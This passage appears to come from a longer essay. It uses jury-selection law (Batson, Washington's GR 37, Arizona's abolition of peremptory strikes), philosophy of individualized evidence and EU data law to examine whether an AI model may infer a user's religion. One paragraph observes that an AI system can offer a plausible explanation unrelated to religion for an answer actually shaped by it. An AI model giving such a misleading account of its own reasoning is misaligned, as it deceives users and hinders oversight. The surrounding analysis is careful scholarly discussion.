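Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the Court's opinion in *Batson* but predicted that it would not end discrimination. Prosecutors can easily think of a neutral reason, such as that the juror has a son of about the defendant's age or never smiled, and judges have little basis for second-guessing it. Marshall also thought that prosecutors could deceive themselves, sincerely finding a Black juror "sullen" for behaviour that would not have seemed sullen to them in a white juror.

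The record since then largely supports him. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of capital trials in North Carolina after *Batson*, in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black jurors but only 25.7% of the others. It also reports that more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had made *Batson* claims by 2010, and that courts had reversed none of their convictions on that ground. Low reversal rates are weak evidence, since some claims must have been unfounded. The gap in strike rates is stronger evidence, though part of the gap could reflect views on the death penalty, which also differ by race. A lawyer who strikes jurors for a sincere reason that never mentions race can still remove far more Black jurors than white ones.

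The procedure can fail badly, as it did in a case the Supreme Court ruled on in May 2026. *Case Summary* (Denning, 2026) describes the trial of Terry Pitchford, who at 18 took part in a Mississippi robbery in which his accomplice killed a shopkeeper. The prosecutor struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. The stated reasons were that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was a young, unmarried father, like Pitchford. The judge called these reasons race-neutral and moved on without letting the defence argue that they were pretexts. The county was 40% Black, but the jury that sentenced Pitchford to death had 11 white members and one Black member.

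The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge had skipped the last step of *Batson*. According to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*, the ruling did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated, and did not automatically give Pitchford a new trial. *Batson* remains the national rule in 2026, but Pitchford needed more than 20 years after the robbery to establish that his judge had not applied it properly.

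AI developers face much the same difficulty. Removing a field labelled "religion" does not stop a system from treating users differently by religion, because it can use their neighbourhood, their first name or a mention of a pastor. If asked why it gave an answer, the system can generate a plausible reason unrelated to religion, just as a lawyer can.

### Washington and Arizona

Since 2018, Washington State's General Rule 37 has required judges to refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection* specifies that this observer knows about unconscious bias, and that the judge need not find deliberate discrimination. The judge therefore doesn't have to determine a lawyer's motives, and the rule also covers lawyers who have deceived themselves about those motives.

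Washington's rule presumes that certain reasons for excluding a juror are invalid because lawyers have historically used them to exclude people by race. These reasons include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, having a child outside marriage and being close to someone with a conviction. At least two of the three reasons in Pitchford's case would have been presumed invalid there. A lawyer can rely on a juror's attitude or body language only if the judge or the other side confirms having seen the behaviour.

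Appeal courts have enforced the rule. *State of Washington v. Amanuel Tesfasilasye* (González, 2022) reversed the decision in a case where the trial judge had allowed strikes against two jurors of colour. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held in *State v. Bell* that appeal judges must decide such questions afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, according to Hall Approved's *Washington Supreme Court, 2025* (2025). But the rule covers only race and ethnicity, so someone who objects to a strike based on sex must still use the weaker federal procedure.

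Arizona went further and abolished peremptory challenges from 2022, as Marshall had wanted. Lawyers there can remove a juror only for a reason the judge accepts. McMurdie and colleagues compared jurors from 2019 and 2022 in Maricopa County, where more than 60% of Arizonans live. They conclude that minorities were better represented after the change and that the problems critics had predicted did not appear. Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries* (2025) is similarly positive. However, McMurdie is a judge who had petitioned for the change, and comparing one year before it with one year after can't rule out other causes, such as the pandemic.

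Critics of abolishing peremptory strikes reasonably worry that biased jurors will stay on juries. *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2022) explains that a judge may keep a juror who admits to a bias but promises to set it aside, and that lawyers could previously use a strike to remove that juror. The experiments by Salerno and colleagues suggest that such promises are unreliable. Abolition therefore works best if judges become more willing to dismiss people who reveal a bias.

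Arizona legislators tried to restore peremptory strikes in criminal trials with a 2022 bill, and in 2025 the state's House of Representatives passed two bills to restore them in civil trials. Legislative records from FastDemocracy's *jurors; peremptory challenge; civil action* (2025) and BillTrack50 (2025) end with the civil bills in the Senate, and neither record shows that a bill became law. The abolition therefore appears to stand in 2026.

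### Strikes for perceived personality

Lawyers also judge jurors by traits that have no history of discrimination. Girvan and colleagues examined one such trait, extraversion, in two studies with 209 and 314 students. Participants watched an expert witness testify that a convicted murderer would remain dangerous, then rated how likely they would be to choose the death penalty. Extraverts gave the testimony less weight if the expert seemed unsure, while introverts were hardly affected. In the first study, which relied on participants' ratings of the expert's confidence, this pattern could have been due to chance. It was clearer in the second, which randomly assigned participants to watch the expert testify with low, medium or high confidence.

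A defence lawyer who expects a confident expert with weak evidence could therefore strike the most talkative people in the pool. Girvan and colleagues think this is acceptable. Nobody has systematically kept extraverts off juries, and extraversion has almost no relationship with race or sex, so such strikes do not reinforce an old prejudice or exclude a group that has suffered from one. They concede that the question is harder for traits such as conscientiousness, for which one study found that average scores differed modestly between Black and white Americans, and they leave open whether lawyers should be free to use such traits.

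Their argument is convincing about extraversion itself but less so about how a lawyer would judge it. The lawyer has to watch strangers in a courtroom and decide who seems outgoing, and Marshall thought racial bias could distort this kind of impression. Washington requires confirmation of such impressions for the same reason. A measured personality score would partly avoid this problem, but lawyers rarely have one.

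### Thomson and Schauer on individualized evidence

The legal rules show that a society can reject an accurate inference, but they don't fully explain what is wrong with one. Philosophers have proposed several answers. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), imagines that a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. The company Red Cab owns six in ten taxis in town, so it is 60% likely to be responsible, and a civil court usually needs only more than 50%. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on this evidence alone.

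Thomson argues that a court needs individualized evidence, which must have the right kind of causal connection with the fact in dispute. A witness who says the taxi was red can provide such evidence, because the taxi's colour caused what the witness saw. Red Cab's share of the taxis would have been the same whichever company's driver was at fault.

The user's mention of a pastor could pass this test. If the user has a pastor because they belong to a church, their faith helped cause the words the assistant read. A rural address would probably fail, since the user would probably live in the same place without the faith. Thomson's view would therefore support the correct guess about religion more if the assistant based it on the pastor than on the address. But it would not support the further step from the user's religion to their opinion of assisted death, because the assistant has only the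 group's figures for that.

This test seems most important when a mistake would impose something on a person. Thomson was writing about courts, which can make a defendant pay. People often sensibly act on odds alone, as when they recommend a restaurant. Her requirement matters more when the assistant is drafting the user's wishes for end-of-life care than when it is choosing which view to explain first.

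Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), doubts that evidence about an individual is so different from generalizations about a group. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is itself a generalization. Even when a user writes that they fear being kept alive by machines, an AI assistant has to draw on what people who write this usually want. According to Schauer, a rule against generalizing would rule out all judgment.

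Schauer would not object to the guess about religion merely because it relies on a generalization. He would ask how well supported the generalization is, and whether there is some other reason not to use it. He argues, for example, that even if race had some predictive value at an airport, officials would probably give it too much weight, and that it may be worth accepting longer queues to avoid this. This is close to O'Connor's view of sex in jury selection. An assistant may well need similar caution about religion, given how strongly prompts can push language models towards stereotypes.

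Schauer is right that we can't avoid generalizing, but some generalizations are better than others. "People who say they fear machines usually want to limit life support" starts from something the user chose to say about the matter in question, unlike "People with pastors usually object to assisted death."

### Treating someone as an individual

People who find group-based predictions disrespectful often say that they want to be treated as individuals. In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about their groups. On this account, an assistant that deliberately ignored a user's religion could fail to treat them as an individual.

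Under this account, the correct guess about religion was permissible, but what the assistant did next was wrong. The user's own view was reasonably available, because the assistant could have asked for it. But a lawyer whose judge allows no questions may have only the juror's age and sex to go on. Similarly, Rid and Wendler designed their predictor for patients who can't answer questions.

A weakness of the account is that it seems to favour a system that collects all the information it can. If an assistant could easily read the user's messages, purchase records and medical records, it would have more relevant information and so, on this account, would treat the user more fully as an individual. Many people would say it treated the user less fully as an individual. The account therefore needs a separate limit on what information a system may obtain.

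Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), connects the idea with autonomy and sets two conditions. We must give reasonable weight to any available, relevant evidence of how a person has shaped their life through their choices. And when we judge what someone will choose, we must do so without belittling their ability to decide for themselves.

Suppose the 68-year-old does object to assisted death, but because of what they saw while nursing a sister through a long illness. Their church had little to do with it. An assistant that infers the user's religion from the pastor, and the objection from the religion, is right about both but answers a religious argument the user has never relied on. On Eidelson's account, the user might still feel insulted because the assistant has treated a conclusion they reached through experience as something that came with their religion.

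His account doesn't imply that a system should always ignore religion. Many people have chosen their faith, or have examined it and kept it, and their faith then reveals a good deal about how they have shaped their lives. For them, an answer that avoided religion could fail the first condition. The assistant can't tell from a mention of a pastor whether the user has chosen or examined their faith in this way, which is another reason to let the user say.

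### Whether moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs

Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that we can wrong someone just by what we believe about them, whereas the accounts so far fault how the assistant reached its conclusion or what it overlooked. In one example, a waiter knows statistics suggesting that Black diners tip less on average, and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. The diner does, but Basu thinks the waiter has still wronged him. She also thinks that moral considerations like these affect how much evidence a person needs before believing something, an idea philosophers call moral encroachment.

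Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's version, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020), is easier to apply to a machine because it concerns accepting a claim rather than believing it, and whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. To accept a claim is to stop allowing for the possibility that it is false. A person can estimate that something is 80% likely without accepting it. Bolinger argues that how much evidence we need before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be.

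A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Let p be the probability that a user objects to assisted death, B the benefit of taking this for granted if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. Taking it for granted is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (L + B)

If a correct assumption does as much good as a mistake does harm, any probability above 50% is enough, so the 59% in Leppert's survey would be sufficient. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct assumption does good, the assistant needs to be about 91% sure.

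Bolinger adds that mistakes based on group attributes repeatedly affect the same people. If a very religious user who accepts assisted death consults ten services, and each assumes that very religious people object to it, all ten will be wrong about this user. If the services made the same number of mistakes at random, about four would be wrong about this user. Measuring each service's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

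On this view, the assistant that correctly guessed the user's religion might still have been wrong to rely on the guess, just as a driver who runs a red light is at fault even if they hit no one. Whether it was wrong depends on the evidence it had and what was at stake. A strong cue could justify using the guess to choose an example, but would hardly justify leaving out the arguments for assisted death.

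Critics think moral encroachment confuses the standards for belief with those for action. They argue that the waiter may be entitled to his prediction as long as he serves the diner as well as anyone else. Georgi Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that the problem with such beliefs is often simply that the evidence doesn't support them. A figure of 59% does not justify believing anything about one person, whatever is at stake. The dispute matters less for an assistant than for the waiter, because an assistant affects a user mainly through what it writes, saves or leaves out. Bolinger's point about repeated mistakes is a good reason for caution under either view.

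### Neutral answers and majority values

Answers that ignore group attributes aren't necessarily neutral, as Kantharuban and colleagues found for recommendations. End-of-life advice can also favour the majority. A standard reply might tell the user to decide what they want and then inform their family, which suits people who see the decision as theirs alone but not a family that expects to make it together.

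A supposedly neutral system burdens mainly minorities. A secular user gets suitable advice without explaining anything, while an observant Muslim or Orthodox Jewish user may have to explain repeatedly what their tradition requires at the end of life. Some of these users would prefer the assistant to assume their community's values from the start. They may regard those values as a considered commitment, and would find it tiring or even disrespectful to be treated as though they had none.

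This is a strong objection to banning group attributes altogether, but it doesn't justify guessing. A developer can test whether the default answer favours the majority, using data about groups without guessing any user's group. The assistant can tell every user that some families decide together and that religious traditions differ on life support. A user who wants the assistant to assume their community's values can say so once and have it remember.

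### Attributes users offer and attributes systems infer

If the 68-year-old writes, "I'm a Methodist, please answer with that in mind," they have chosen to disclose their religion and asked the assistant to use it. That largely removes the complaint about disrespect. The complaint about influence remains, because they may still hear only one side, but this is now at least partly their own decision.

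However, when a user offers an attribute for one purpose, using it for another is closer to guessing. A user who mentions being Catholic while asking for meatless Lent recipes has not asked for Catholic advice on assisted death, and most US Catholics in Leppert's survey don't consider it morally wrong. An assistant with memory could easily carry the remark from one conversation to the other.

When a system infers an attribute, the user has no opportunity to withhold it, and a correct inference can do more harm than a wrong one. For example, someone who has secretly left their family's religion, or joined one the family rejects, might share a computer with a relative who sees the assistant's replies. A correct guess could expose them, whereas a wrong one would cause confusion, so the danger grows as predictions become more accurate.

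The mention of a pastor falls between the two, because the user mentioned the pastor and the assistant inferred the rest. The assistant could reasonably use the fact as given, for example by suggesting that the user discuss the question with the pastor if that would help, without deciding what the user believes.

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) list benefits of personalization that include more useful answers, greater autonomy for users and better representation of people who are badly served by a model aligned to an average. The risks they list include loss of privacy, excessive reliance on the system, polarisation, and profiling that reduces people to simplified categories. The benefits for autonomy and representation are much easier to secure with attributes that users offer,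 because users then choose how to describe themselves to the system. Profiling and loss of privacy are greater risks when the system infers those attributes.

They propose limiting personalization at several levels. Laws would rule out some behaviour for every system, providers would add their own restrictions, and users could adjust the rest to suit their preferences. This works well when a user asks for something harmful, because the outer limits still apply. It is less helpful with the 68-year-old, who never asked for personalization. A provider would have to add a rule about when a system may rely on an inference instead of a stated preference, and for something as sensitive as religion it would be sensible to require the user's agreement.

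### Inferred traits in European law

European law restricts some of these inferences. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. It does not list age or sex. There are exceptions, including when the person has explicitly consented to the processing for a specific purpose or has clearly made the information public.

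The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled that the list also covers information that can be inferred indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, an official had to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

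If an assistant saves the note "probably religious" about an identifiable user in Europe, the company behind it will generally need explicit consent or another legal exception, even if the note is true. The same applies if the user stated their religion, because mentioning it in a private conversation neither makes it public nor gives explicit consent to every later use. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a guess that exists only briefly in a model's internal numbers and that nobody saves or reads. The EU's AI Act separately bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their religion or political opinions. This ban covers a voice assistant that guesses a user's faith from the sound of their speech, but not a guess based on a typed message about a pastor.
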